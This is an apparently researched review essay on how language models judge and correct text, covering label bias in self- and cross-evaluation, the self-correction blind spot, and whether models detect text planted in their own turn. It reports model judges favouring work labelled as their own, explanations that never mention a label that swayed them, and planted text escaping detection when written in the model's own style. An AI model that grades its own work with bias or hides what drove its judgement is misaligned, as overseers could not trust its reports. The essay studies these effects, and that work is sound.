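A label that names a particular model also brings in that model's reputation. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one blog post for each of ten titles. The three models then voted for the best post on each title when the posts carried no model names, the true names or swapped names.

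Without names, each model gave its own posts between 45% and 50% of its votes. Under the true names, Claude's share for itself rose from 46.7% to 60%, while Gemini's fell from 45.3% to 11.3%. When the names were swapped, Gemini gave its own posts 51.4% and Claude gave its own only 18.5%. For both models, the name "Claude" raised the share they gave their own posts, and the name "Gemini" lowered it.

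The votes in one of the swaps don't support Saraf and colleagues' claim that the judges there favoured the posts they believed to be their own. Gemini favoured the posts with Claude's name, and Claude gave 54.2% of its votes to the posts with ChatGPT's name, which Claude had actually written. The judges did rate posts 8 to 10 points higher for informativeness when the posts falsely carried the judge's own name. With only ten titles and three judges, the exact sizes of these effects mean little, but the votes show that a name can outweigh any advantage a post gets from being the judge's own. The KAIST study avoided this problem by using "your own" and "another language model" instead of model names.

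### Human, expert and machine

Judges also respond to labels that don't refer to them. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better text in 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. A line after each pair gave each text an invented source. The researchers then swapped the sources and measured how much more often the first text won when it had the better label.

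When the two labels were "human" and "LLM", the human label gave a text an advantage of 4 points with GPT-4o on factual answers and 16 on stories. With Gemini, the advantage was 6 and 22 points. The label "expert" affected GPT-4o more than "human" did. Neither model's explanations of its choices mentioned a label, so reading them would not have revealed the bias.

Labels shift trust in health advice in the same direction. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 150 health questions, each with one answer by a professional and one by GPT-4o, and labelled each answer once as human and once as AI. All eight judge models trusted an answer more when it was labelled as human, although the difference was not significant for every model. Forty human participants showed the same bias.

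Sun and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a network puts on an earlier token, in six open models. At the moment of rating, the models gave each token of the label more attention than each token of the answer, especially under the human label. Their ratings were less certain under the AI label. But a meaningless placeholder in the label's position drew the most attention of all, so attention is a poor measure of how much a model trusts a source. The researchers caution that these measurements are correlational and don't establish what caused the ratings.

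People and models don't always share these biases. For *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. People rated the faulty comments at 3.35 out of 5 when the label named a human author and 2.53 when it named an AI. The models' ratings barely changed with the label, and no difference between labels was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. No label named the rater as the comment's author.

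### Why stories moved and code reviews hardly did

The "own" label clearly raised scores in the story task. It had little effect on the code security ratings that Khullar and colleagues collected, and almost none in a small pilot on draft revision.

The conflict is partly a matter of scale. The label effect on research proposals was 0.20 points out of ten, which is smaller than the half-point range that contained most scores in the code study. A small label effect could therefore exist in code review too.

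The effect in the story task is still larger, at 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. One explanation is that judges use labels when a task has no clear right answer. This fits the results of *The Silent Judge*, where the human label counted for more in stories than in factual answers. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, found an average shift of 23% for stories and 18% for factual answers across all its labels, which also covered things like the author's age and education. But labels about when a text was written swayed GPT-4o more on factual answers (30 points) than on stories (16 points).

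GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were tested in both the health study and the fallacy study. They trusted health answers more when these were labelled as human-written, but the label made little difference to how they rated an argument's logic. This suggests that the label's effect depends on the task, though the two studies also used different prompts and materials. Such a difference would make sense, because who wrote an answer is relevant to whether to trust it but has no bearing on whether an argument is valid.

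Labels can sway a judge even on questions that have right answers. On the latitude questions that Kumaran and colleagues used, naming another model as the author removed the whole advantage of a visible answer. Gemma could not look up the latitudes and was often unsure of them. The label's effect may depend on how firmly the judge can settle the question for itself. Researchers could test this with the KAIST data, because each judge rated every selection three times without a label. If the label changed a judge's ratings most on the selections where its three unlabeled ratings disagreed most, uncertainty would be a likely cause.

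An explicit "other" label accounts for much of the gap in the story task, where the "own" label alone added only 0.15 points to the blind score. But it does not explain the conflict by itself, because the same contrast made little difference in the code study and the pilot on draft revision.

The choice of models may still explain the difference between the two studies. The story judges are mostly models from 2026, the newest models in the code study date from August 2025, and no model took part in both. All ten story judges moved in the same direction, so a few unusual models are less likely to have produced the effect, but newer models in general may respond more strongly to the label "your own". Having the KAIST judges rate code patches under the same two labels would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the models.

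## Correcting errors in the model's own text and in supplied text

Khullar and colleagues found that models often rate faulty code too highly when it appears in their own turn. Models may also leave an error in their own turn uncorrected and build on it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either into the model's own unfinished answer or into the user's message, and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. Models did much worse when the error was in their own answer, which Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot.

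### One error in two places

In the simplest example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model continues an assistant turn that already contains "The answer is 3." In the other condition, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. In the example Tsui prints, the model ended its turn without adding anything when the error was in its own turn, but said that 3 was wrong when the error was in the user's message.

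Tsui built three test sets:

- SCLI5 ("Self-Correct Like I am 5") has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers. Some ask for the next letter of the alphabet or the larger of two numbers.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school maths problems. GPT-4.1 introduced one mistake into the worked solution of each.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 harder maths problems, with mistakes that a language model really made, though not the model under test.

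The blind spot compares the share of errors that a model overcomes in each place:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the assistant turn) / (share corrected in the user's message).

A blind spot of 0 means that the model corrects errors equally often in its own turn and in the user's message, and 1 means that it corrects none in its own turn. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message and 42.7% of those in its own turn, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997 = 0.572.

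The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even when the gap between the two correction rates is modest. On PRM800K-SC, Claude 3.5 Haiku corrected 38.2% of errors in the user's message and 8.0% in its own turn, a gap of 30 points and a blind spot of 0.79. Sonnet 4 had a wider gap, 57 points, but a lower blind spot of 0.57.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that either had no reasoning training or had their reasoning mode switched off. Tsui also added the word "Wait" after the error in the assistant turn, which reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The table shows the average share of errors that the 14 models corrected.

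| Test set | Error in the user's message | Error in the assistant turn | Assistant turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, and Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%.

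### Continuing a text and answering a question

Moving an error from the user's message to the assistant turn also changes the model's task, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that models are blind to their own errors. The model has to reply to a wrong answer in the user's message, but it only has to continue from one in the assistant turn, where nobody has asked it to check anything. "The answer is 3." is already a complete reply, so the model will most likely stop there. Few written solutions break off to retract the last line, so coherence pressure could produce this result even if the model doesn't treat its own words differently.

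Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the turn, and limits the claim to "conversational role rather than authorship".

A fairer comparison would ask the model to check the text in both cases. Chen and colleagues planted wrong claims in models' reasoning and ended every version with the same request to audit the reasoning so far. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B named and rejected the claim in 16.7% of cases when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning. The rate was 43.3% when a user message repeated the claim and 70.0% when a memory block did.

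Repetition alone explains little of this, because repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning added only 6.7 points. Formatting explains more, since wrapping the repeated claim in meaningless tags that named no speaker added 23.3 points, almost half of the 53.3 added by the memory block. Setting a claim apart from the surrounding text seems to help the model single it out, and an outside role helps further. Each rate comes from only 30 problems, so one problem changes a rate by 3.3 points.

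So even when the model has to check its work, the role affects whether it names the error, though it has less effect on the final answer. Chen and colleagues found that the model often recalculated the right value without mentioning the wrong one. When they scored only final answers, the differences between versions were at most 17 points and not significant, whereas Tsui found much larger gaps in final answers. This suggests that much of the blind spot comes from comparing a model that is only continuing its text with one that has something to respond to, although the two studies used different errors and mostly different models.

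Another control would keep the task the same but change the speaker, by having the model continue a user's half-written message that has just given a wrong answer. If the simulated user corrected the answer as rarely as the assistant does, the blind spot would apply to unfinished text in general.

### Errors that the models really made

In the main experiment, Tsui planted the errors in the model's own turn. If a model makes a mistake because it doesn't know the right answer, its failure to correct the mistake doesn't show whether the mistake's location matters. Planting errors let Tsui first establish that the model could correct them.

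In a smaller test on real errors, Tsui took wrong answers that three small models had given and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models then corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of these answers, depending on the model and the material.

These rates are far lower than those for planted errors. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65.2% of the planted school maths errors in a user's message, but only 9.9% of its own errors from another collection of maths problems. That collection is harder, which accounts for some of the difference. But most of these real errors remained uncorrected even when they were moved to the user's message, so their place in the model's own turn was not the main obstacle.

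Tsui treats the 4.3–10.8% as errors the models knew enough to catch. But the test included only failed attempts, and a model that tried the same problem again without seeing its earlier answer would also succeed some of the time. Without the success rate of such new attempts, we can't tell how many of the corrections happened because the error was moved.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) also found that models corrected few of their own errors without outside help. A DeepSeek model corrected 16.7%, GPT-3.5 26.8% and a Claude model 29.1%. The DeepSeek model was the most accurate to begin with, at 94%, so its few errors may have been harder to correct.

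In that study, detecting more errors also did not mean correcting more. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of the errors but corrected only about a quarter, while the Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected more. GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% when it was given its own guess about the error's location. A wrong guess could easily mislead the model, so directing a model to an error in its own text may not help unless the location is right.

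### What "Wait" implies about training

Adding the word "Wait" leaves the error in the assistant turn, but models then correct most of the errors they could correct in a user's message. So they can correct errors in the assistant turn, but without "Wait" they tended not to start.

Tsui traces this to the examples used in later training. In five common collections of ordinary chat training data, the typical answer contained no correction markers, such as "Wait", "However" or "Hold on". In two collections generated by reasoning models, the median answers contained 30 and 170 markers. Models trained on polished answers therefore have few examples of an assistant changing course partway through. On this account, coherence pressure keeps an error in place, but adding "Wait" makes a change of course the natural continuation, so the same pressure then helps to remove the error.

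The benchmark may overstate how much "Wait" helps, because every item contains an error. A model that always switched its answer after "Wait" would do well on the 142 of 286 trivial questions that offer only two numbers to choose from. Switching can't explain the gains on the maths problems, where the model has to find the right value. Testing "Wait" after correct answers would show how often it makes a model abandon them.

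Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, had small blind spots and sometimes negative ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had blind spots of −0.03 on GSM8K-SC and −0.05 on PRM800K-SC, so it did slightly better with errors in its own turn. Qwen3-14B can run with or without reasoning, using the same weights. Averaged over the three test sets, it corrected 11.7% of the errors in its own turn with reasoning off, 84.3% with reasoning on, and 86.8% with reasoning off and "Wait" added.

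Tsui then tested the training explanation by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. The blind spot fell by 76.0% on average. On GSM8K-SC, the share of errors the model corrected in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with maths, so the model had mainly learned a habit of correcting. The 76.0% figure slightly overstates the improvement, because the model also corrected fewer GSM8K-SC errors in the user's message (55.6%, down from 65.2%), which also shrinks the measured blind spot.

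In a further experiment on two small models, Tsui measured the average difference between a model's internal values when an error was in the assistant turn and when it was in the user's message. Tsui then shifted the values towards those for the user's message while the model was processing an error in its own turn. At a moderate strength, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's correction rate on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the values in this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way.

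The direction could represent who wrote the text or whether it is time to reply. At the strongest setting, Llama-3.1-8B sometimes opened a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as if it were replying to its own text. This behavior fits the second interpretation at least as well as the first.

### A theory of growing errors

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) proposes a mathematical explanation in which an error the model generates disturbs its internal state, and the disturbance grows until the model can no longer recognise the error.

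Let h_t be the list of internal values at step t. The theory assumes that each step adds something to the previous state:

h_t = h_{t−1} + f(h_{t−1}, earlier tokens).

It also assumes that f is smooth, that no single step magnifies a disturbance without limit, and that one direction of growth dominates. The matrix J_t describes how a small change in the state at step t − 1 alters the state at step t. Multiplying these matrices over all T steps gives a matrix F for the whole passage. Its spectral radius ρ, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, determines whether disturbances grow or fade when F is applied repeatedly. In one dimension, a disturbance multiplied by 1.1 at each step is about 2.6 times as large after ten steps, while one multiplied by 0.9 shrinks to about a third of its original size.

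By the main theorem, the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ ≥ 1. In the proof, a generated error then grows until the model assigns the wrong continuation at least as much probability as the right one. A user's error enters as fixed text, so the model can check it against a state the error has not disturbed.

A second theorem covers words like "Wait". If κ measures how strongly such a word changes the internal state, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the word should trigger correction when

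κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

In Petrova and Vejsiu's test of four text models, the two without reasoning training had estimated ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%. The two with reasoning training had estimated ρ values of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. These results agree with the theorem, but the models form just two groups that differ in training, so any property that reasoning training changes could separate them equally well.

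The theory has more basic problems. Tsui's benchmark inserts the errors in both places, so none of them is a generated error whose disturbance could grow. Even in ordinary use, a network computes the same values for a given sequence of tokens whether it sampled them or someone else typed them. The starting equation also doesn't describe transformers, the networks behind these models. In a transformer, the additions connect successive layers working on one token, and information from earlier tokens reaches later ones through attention.

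The result about "Wait" doesn't hold up either. Its proof derives the condition κ < (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) and then concludes the opposite. The numerical check assumes ρ = 0.95, which gives a threshold of about 0.026. The estimated κ for "Wait" is 0.243, so the condition fails. At that ρ, the main theorem also predicts no blind spot for "Wait" to remove. One of the paper's tables gives an average blind spot of 64.5% for its four models, though their individual rates average about 36%. Tsui's training explanation has much better support, because changing the training data changed the result.

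### Review in a fresh session

If errors are harder to correct in the turn where they occur, a simple remedy is to copy the work into a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 pieces of code, technical writing and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Song planted five errors in each, 150 in all, and had the same model look for them under four conditions.

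The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of reported problems that match a planted error) with recall (the share of planted errors found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A reviewer who reports four problems, two of them among the five planted errors, has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.44.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
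|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Only the finished work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the task | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). But its lead over a single review in the same session could easily be chance (p = 0.26), and its lead over the fresh session with the task was just short of significance (p = 0.057).

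These results come from a revised version. In March 2026, Song reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. The revision excludes one of the three runs of the single same-session review. In that run, 92% of the recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song could no longer confirm that they came from the model. Including the run would make all three differences significant. The ranking also changed between runs, with the fresh session coming first only in the first run.

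The single same-session review is the most informative comparison for the blind spot, because the model has to look for errors in both cases and the clearest difference is whether the work is part of its conversation. The 1.5-point gap is little evidence that models overlook errors in their own turn when asked to look. The second same-session review did worse partly because the model reported more false alarms. The model could also see an earlier review, which may have encouraged it to look for something new to add.

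The difference in language makes these results harder to interpret. The work and the same-session reviews were in Korean, but the fresh reviews were in English. The model may reason better in English, but the program that matched findings to planted errors compared words with a Korean list, so it may have undercounted the errors that the English reviews found.

### Offering the author a fix that works

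A model could also recognise an error but defend its text anyway. Guey and Bougault found no sign of this in their draft-revision experiment, where models rejected valid fixes to their own drafts no more often than other models did.

Two pilots led to this design. One used only labels and offered 35 valid fixes for 11 drafts, often several similar ones for the same fault. In about half of all rejections, the stated reason was that another edit already dealt with the problem, which made the rejection rates hard to interpret. The other pilot offered one fix per draft and let the real author decide in its original conversation. Authors and other models each accepted 84.0% of the fixes, but with only 27 drafts, the interval for the difference ran from −13.6 to +13.6 points.

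In the full experiment, the results depended heavily on which models judged each author's drafts:

| Author | Drafts | Rejected by the author | Rejected by other models | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 |

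GPT-4o mini, whose drafts went to lenient judges, looks slightly defensive about its own work, while Llama-3.3-70B looks very open to correction, but its drafts went to strict judges. Guey and Bougault suggest having every other model judge each draft, which would make the comparison fairer. They also caution that the study could miss effects smaller than about 13 points.

In 38 of the 39 cases where authors rejected a fix, they said it had a specific flaw, such as breaking a limerick's rhyme scheme. In the remaining case, the author simply preferred the original. These stated reasons may not be the real causes, though, and without the same breakdown for the other models, we can't tell whether authors' objections differ from theirs.

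These fixes corrected simple, checkable faults, so the experiment doesn't show whether authors are more reluctant when a correction concerns an argument or style.

### Resistance to correct feedback

Models can also fail to use a correction when they have no evident reason to reject it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, on problems from nine sets. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, given the correct answer and often the full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The model then tried again, up to ten times, and could see all its earlier attempts and the feedback.

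Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below what the models could have reached by using all the feedback. Even the best models ended 15–25% below that ceiling on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, and 3–8% below it on graduate-level science questions. The researchers used another model to classify the errors that the two versions of Claude 3.7 still made on four of the sets. It classified between 62.8% and 100% of them, depending on the set and version, as failures to use clear and accurate feedback. Its labels matched human ones in 96% of checked cases.

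Jiang and colleagues looked for a cause and ruled out several. Models that were more confident in their first answers were not more resistant, and neither familiar topics nor longer solutions made much difference. Different models also got stuck on different questions.

Repetition caused some of the errors. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after feedback had ruled them out. When the researchers sampled 25 new answers and discarded those the model had already tried, accuracy improved but stayed below the ceiling. Some of that gain comes from elimination, since a four-option question has only one option left after three wrong answers.

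Models could resist feedback this way even if they don't favor their own work. Earlier wrong answers in the context make similar answers more likely, as they do when errors snowball, and a model may be unable to apply the feedback. But the experiment can't show whether authorship also matters, because the models always revised their own attempts. Giving a model another model's failed attempts, with the same feedback, would test that.

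Models do use most feedback on other kinds of tasks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised flawed answers with and without a user's comment on the flaw. For deliberately introduced flaws, the comment raised the share that a large model fixed from 86.3% to 95.6%, and the share that a small model fixed from 42.7% to 77.9%. For natural examples, the large model's rate rose from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%. The small model gained more, which suggests that it often missed the flaw but would fix it once someone pointed it out.

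## Noticing that words in the model's own turn are not its own

A model can fix or ignore a sentence inserted into its turn without detecting that someone else wrote it. Researchers have looked for signs of detection in how the network processes text and in how the model answers when asked whether it wrote the words in its turn.

### Lower entropy on the model's own text

G. and Lindsey measured output entropy, which is low when a model is confident about the next token. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read its own answers and those of four other chat models to 20 questions, such as how airplanes stay in the sky. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers, even when they appeared in the user turn or in plain text without role markers. Placing the answers in the assistant turn lowered its entropy further and widened the gap between its own answers and the other models' answers.

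The researchers had all five models read all five sets of answers in the assistant turn, and each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Llama's low entropy on its own answers therefore can't be explained just by their being easier to predict. If it could, Qwen would also have had its lowest entropy on Llama's answers.

The entropy of the base version of Llama, which has had only pretraining, was nearly the same on all the answers, whoever had written them, and role markers made only a modest difference. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the answers counted as Llama's own came from the chat version, so the base model had produced none of them.

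The gap grows with model size, from essentially none at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The effect in the paper's abstract is much larger, with entropy three to four times lower on a model's own text "across model families and size classes", which doesn't fit the result for the smallest models. Some of the paper's most striking contrasts also involve differences other than authorship. Llama's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages, but these also differ in format and kind of text.

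### Training stages and personas

OLMo-3 32B is an open model with a saved version from each stage of its training. G. and Lindsey had each version read its own answers and those of the five other models.

| Version | What the new stage trains | Entropy on own answers, assistant turn | Entropy on own answers, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Predicting text | No clear difference | No clear difference |
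| After supervised fine-tuning | Imitating example answers | Lower than on others' | Higher than on others' |
| After direct preference optimization | Favouring the better of two answers | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Producing answers that pass an automatic check | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap |

The base version read its own answers here, so this is better evidence that pretraining alone doesn't produce the gap. The gap appears surprisingly early. In supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, a model learns from answers collected in advance, not from what it samples during training, so it can come to process its own text differently without any practice on its own outputs. G. and Lindsey suggest that training on assistant text makes the model more confident on such text, so its text contains fewer surprising tokens,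 which makes it more confident still.

One weakness is that the model and the text it read changed together. A later version may write more predictable answers, which any model would process with lower entropy. Having every version read every other version's answers would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the text.

The effect also depends on the character the model is playing. When the researchers told all five models to act as a pirate, or all five to act as a scientist, each still had its lowest entropy on its own answers. They then had Llama write under eight personas and read the results under each of the eight. Entropy was lower when the writing and reading personas matched than when they differed, and lowest when both were the default assistant. Llama wrote all these texts with the same weights, so sharing weights with the author is not enough for the full effect.

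### From surprise to entropy

G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to surprise. They took a fixed context, appended one possible next token, and measured how the entropy of the following prediction changed. They repeated this with tokens ranging from very likely to unlikely. If H is the entropy before the token, S is the token's surprise and H′ is the entropy after it, the results roughly follow a straight line:

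(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β.

The fraction on the right measures how much more surprising the token was than expected. The number a is how strongly entropy responds to this excess, and β is the change in entropy when the token is exactly as surprising as expected. The value of a was similar for the chat model in a chat, the chat model reading web text, and the base model reading web text. But β was strongly negative in the chat and close to zero in the other two cases.

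To see what this means, suppose that H is 2 bits and a is 0.3, and that β is −0.2 in a chat and 0 elsewhere. (These values are invented.)

| Surprise of the added token | Excess, (S − H) / H | Next entropy outside a chat | Next entropy in a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | −0.5 | 1.7 bits | 1.3 bits |
| 2 bits | 0 | 2.0 bits | 1.6 bits |
| 4 bits | 1 | 2.6 bits | 2.2 bits |

On a model's own text, the excess of surprise over entropy averages zero, and in a chat the negative β then lowers entropy. On another author's text, surprise usually exceeds entropy, which raises entropy again.

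The sampler can produce the same effect in the base model. When the sampler favours probable tokens, surprise stays below entropy, and the base model becomes more confident as it writes. Entropy rises when the sampler picks improbable tokens more often.

To test whether surprise causes the change, the researchers grouped the network's internal values by how surprising the latest token was and averaged them within each group. Output entropy fell when they shifted the values towards the average for unsurprising tokens and rose when they shifted them towards the average for surprising ones. The network also has internal values that track its entropy, but these seem to be mostly a by-product, because shifting them across a range of 0.93 nats moved output entropy in chats by only 0.04 nats.

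The negative β needs more caution because all the chat measurements were taken at the first word of a reply, while the others came from web passages. A reply's first word may determine a lot about what follows, whatever the format, so β could partly reflect the position in the text.

### Low surprise or a self?

Authorship isn't part of this relation. The researchers chose the appended tokens, and an equally surprising token from another author should have the same effect. The response to excess surprise was also about as strong in the base model, which shows no gap between its own text and other text. So the mechanism explains how familiar text could make a model more confident without the model representing that text as its own.

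In one control, G. and Lindsey kept the model and chat format fixed but replaced the model's replies with those of a much smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B. The original model then encoded surprise and entropy along almost unrelated internal directions. This shows that it processes the two kinds of reply differently, but they probably also differed in style and quality. The researchers leave open how the model distinguishes them, and they didn't compare a model's own answers with equally unsurprising ones by another author.

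However, low surprise is a poor explanation for what models say about authorship. A companion study, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), reports that Llama has very low entropy when reading famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, but almost never claims to have written them.

### Swapping the stored question

A chat model seems to settle on a topic before it writes its first word. G. and Lindsey collected 50 answers to each of eight open requests, such as a request to think of a food. The chat version of Llama kept to fewer topics than the base version.

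The researchers then took openings such as "Haggis is" from answers to the specific request and used them to start answers to the open one. In all eight cases, the chat model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher with the open request. The base model showed the reverse. (One sentence in the paper swaps the chat model's two conditions, but the plotted results and the paper's conclusions agree.) Only the request differed, so the model was reacting to how the opening fitted the request. Showing that the opening violated a plan would also require the entropy of answers in which the model had chosen haggis freely.

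For explicit reports, the researchers told Llama that there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the start of its answer. It had to answer the request, examine its answer, and end with the verdict "prefilled" or "not prefilled". They then replaced the intermediate values that the network had stored for one request with those for its partner. They did this in both directions:

- Llama chose a food freely and correctly answered "not prefilled". When the researchers swapped in the stored values from "Describe haggis", the verdict became "prefilled". They found a timing of the swap that worked in all eight domains.
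- Llama received a planted "Haggis is" after the open request and answered "prefilled". In the five domains where short openings reliably led to this verdict, its probability was between 0.56 and 0.99. Swapping in the values from "Describe haggis" lowered it to 0.16 in one domain and below 0.01 in the others.

The swap worked even when it was made after the model had finished its answer and was about to examine it. The values stored for the answer itself stayed the same, so the model can't just be retrieving a judgement it made while writing. It must compare the answer with the request when it examines the answer.

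G. and Lindsey also tested whether this comparison uses surprise. The swap changes what later tokens retrieve from the request, and they separated the part of that change along the internal directions for surprise and entropy from the rest. Adding only the part along those directions didn't change the verdict, while adding only the rest had the full effect of the swap. They conclude that explicit reports of a prefill rely on a different mechanism from the drop in entropy on a model's own text. The evidence is fairly direct, but it comes from one model and a few short prompts, and the conclusion depends on the directions they found capturing most of what the network represents about surprise.

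It is less clear whether the model used its own intention. The swap replaces both the request and any plan the model formed while reading it. After the swap, Llama's context in effect contains a request to describe haggis and an answer about another food, which any reader would find suspicious. Even without the swap, "Haggis is" is an abrupt reply to someone who asked you to think of a food. If another model could spot the same prefills from the transcript alone, special access to intentions would not be needed to explain the result.

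### Disowning a word

Jack Lindsey had earlier run a related test on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). A model read a sentence and had to give the first word that came to mind, but the experimenter filled in its answer with a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, the user asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models typically answered that it was an accident.

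Lindsey then gave the network an artificial trace of an intention to write "bread". He recorded the network's internal values after the request "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average for other words, and added the resulting pattern to the network's values at a point before the planted word. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted "bread" as intended and made up an explanation for why the word had come to mind. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in many other Claude models.

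Three details make this more convincing. Adding the pattern only later, while the model read the user's question about the word, had no similar effect, so the model wasn't just responding to the idea of bread being active when it answered. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the pattern had overwritten what it read. And he measured the effect against trials with no added pattern or with a random concept, whichever had fewer apologies, so the match between pattern and word mattered. By contrast, in the related task of noticing an added pattern, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that large open models could detect that something was wrong without reliably identifying the concept.

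Lindsey proposes that the network compares the word in its turn with what it had been about to produce. In Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network's layers, while two other tests of introspection worked best about two thirds of the way through. The difference suggests that a separate mechanism checks outputs.

The added pattern could also work by making "bread" seem a natural response to the sentence. The model would then be judging whether the context explains the word, which it could do for any speaker. To test this, one could plant the same word in a user's turn and ask the model whether the user meant it. If the added pattern changed that judgement just as much, the check would apply to speakers in general. Lindsey lists as an open question how far models tie such internal states to the assistant character in particular.

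### Planted preferences

Wang and colleagues inserted longer passages that argued against a model's stable preferences on everyday choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters. In the main test, the tested model had written these arguments itself, but in response to an instruction, not to the question they now followed.

The researchers measured two things. A model resisted the planted text if its final answer departed from the planted position. It detected the text if it answered "not me" when the researchers asked afterwards whether anyone had tampered with its earlier words. It had to answer at once, without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 gave these results on about 650 questions:

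| Where the opposing text stood | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's thinking | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| At the start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| In a complete earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

(The "thinking" was a visible block at the start of the reply, because the service doesn't let outsiders write Claude's real hidden reasoning.)

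Opus 4.5 never disowned its untouched answers, a false-positive rate of 0%. This may be partly because it is generally reluctant to answer "not me", since it also accepted most of the planted text. Asking a different question changed the result a great deal. For opposing text in its thinking, letting Opus 4.5 reason before it answered raised its balanced accuracy from 72% to 96%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of planted texts detected and the share of genuine ones accepted, so guessing gives 50%.

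Across all models and conditions, detection and resistance had a correlation of only 0.08, but they can still be related in individual replies. With planted thinking, the published shares imply that Opus 4.5 resisted in about 68% of the cases it detected and 38% of those it didn't. But the question about tampering came after the reply, and a model that has returned to its usual answer can notice that this answer contradicts the planted text. Resistance may therefore lead to detection as well as result from it.

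### Style and preference

To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the planted arguments without changing the position. For Opus 4.5, the new wording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, which would raise a detection rate of 20% to about 54%. Arguing against the model's preference instead of for it multiplied the odds by only 1.7. The other two Claude models also responded mainly to style. Gemini 3 Flash clearly responded to the direction of the argument but not to rewording. Four of the eight models almost never detected the planted arguments.

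In all eight models, an argument against the model's preference multiplied the odds of resistance by between 6.5 and 32, compared with an argument for it. The author's style had small effects in different directions. Resistance also rose with the consistency of a model's original preference, while detection stayed about the same.

The role of style became clearer when the researchers made the planted text sound more like the tested model's usual writing. They showed the model five of its ordinary answers and had it imitate them when writing the planted text. Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0% and from 9% to 0%. Resistance also fell, but less. Even Gemma 3 27B, which was close to chance in the main test, disowned 95.7% of texts rewritten in a cute internet dialect full of misspellings, but only 1.0% of texts rewritten in capitals with many exclamation marks.

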